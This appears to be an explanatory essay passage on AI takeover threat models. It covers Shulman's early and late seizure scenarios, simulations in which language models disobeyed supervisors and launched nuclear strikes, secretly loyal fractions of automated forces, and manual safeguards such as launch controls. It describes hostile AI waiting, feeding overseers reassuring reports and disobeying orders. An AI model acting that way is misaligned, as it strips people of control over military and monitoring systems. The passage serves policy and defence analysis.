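Shulman distinguishes between an early attempt and a late one. In an early attempt, the AI acts while armed forces and industry still depend on people. It has to rely on methods that take more knowledge than equipment, such as theft, hired helpers, threats and deals with governments. Everything above about deception and allies applies here.

In a late attempt, the AI waits while people build large numbers of robots and automated weapons, partly because each country fears falling behind its rivals. They do not realise that hostile AI controls the software. Then somebody gives an order to the military and, as Shulman put it to Patel, "the order is not obeyed". By then the AI does not need to recruit or fool anyone, because machines already do the work that people used to do.

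The need for people gives a patient attacker a reason to wait. Shulman says an AI might still move early, because people could discover it during the delay or newer AI systems with different goals could replace it. But if the attacker can wait, a quiet period does not show that a country's systems are secure. Shulman thinks the decisive loss could come long before any fighting, when people lose control of the computers they use to train and monitor AI while every report they receive still looks good.

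*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites military simulations in which Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models, and some disobeyed a supervisor's commands and carried out nuclear strikes. Those models are now old, and playing a role in a simulation is very different from controlling a real force. The experiments make it more believable that a single system would disobey orders, but they do not show that many systems would coordinate a takeover.

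The need for people could also stop limiting a seizure well before a military is fully automated. Davidson told Filan that a seizure might succeed if 10 percent of an automated force were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Forethought adds that many military systems may share the same weaknesses, especially if one company's AI designs most of them. A few flaws could then expose a large part of the force at once.

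Partial automation would help with some aims sooner than others, because machines will probably be able to move and aim weapons long before they can repair them. Suppose an army had enough armed robots to occupy a capital, and each ran for an average of 100 hours before breaking down. With enough power and ammunition, 79 percent would still work after a day but only 19 percent after a week. The robots might last long enough for a coup if the rest of the military accepted the result quickly, but not nearly long enough to control a population unless people or other machines repaired them.

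Robots are unlikely to remain too expensive for the remaining manual jobs for long. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 with mass production. Human maintainers work about 3,040 hours a week to support one drone patrol. If robots needed the same number of hours, they would cost about $55,000 a week at $18 an hour and $3,000 at $1 an hour. No robot can do that work yet, and Forethought acknowledges that it would take significant technical progress.

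So most of the protection that manual work gives is temporary, because it comes from the current limits of robotics and was not designed to keep out attackers. The exceptions are safeguards that armed forces keep manual on purpose, such as the launch controls of nuclear missiles and India's rule about detaching missile connectors. Forethought proposes similar barriers for automated forces. Several independent companies would supply their AI, and no single person would be able to command enough machines to stage a coup.

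A government could extend that approach to conventional weapons by requiring someone to connect or unlock each launcher by hand, even after machines could do it. Crews would be slower to fire if attacked by surprise, and more of them would have to work in dangerous places. Armed forces would probably accept these drawbacks for long-range missiles in peacetime, but much less readily for air defences, which may have only seconds to respond.
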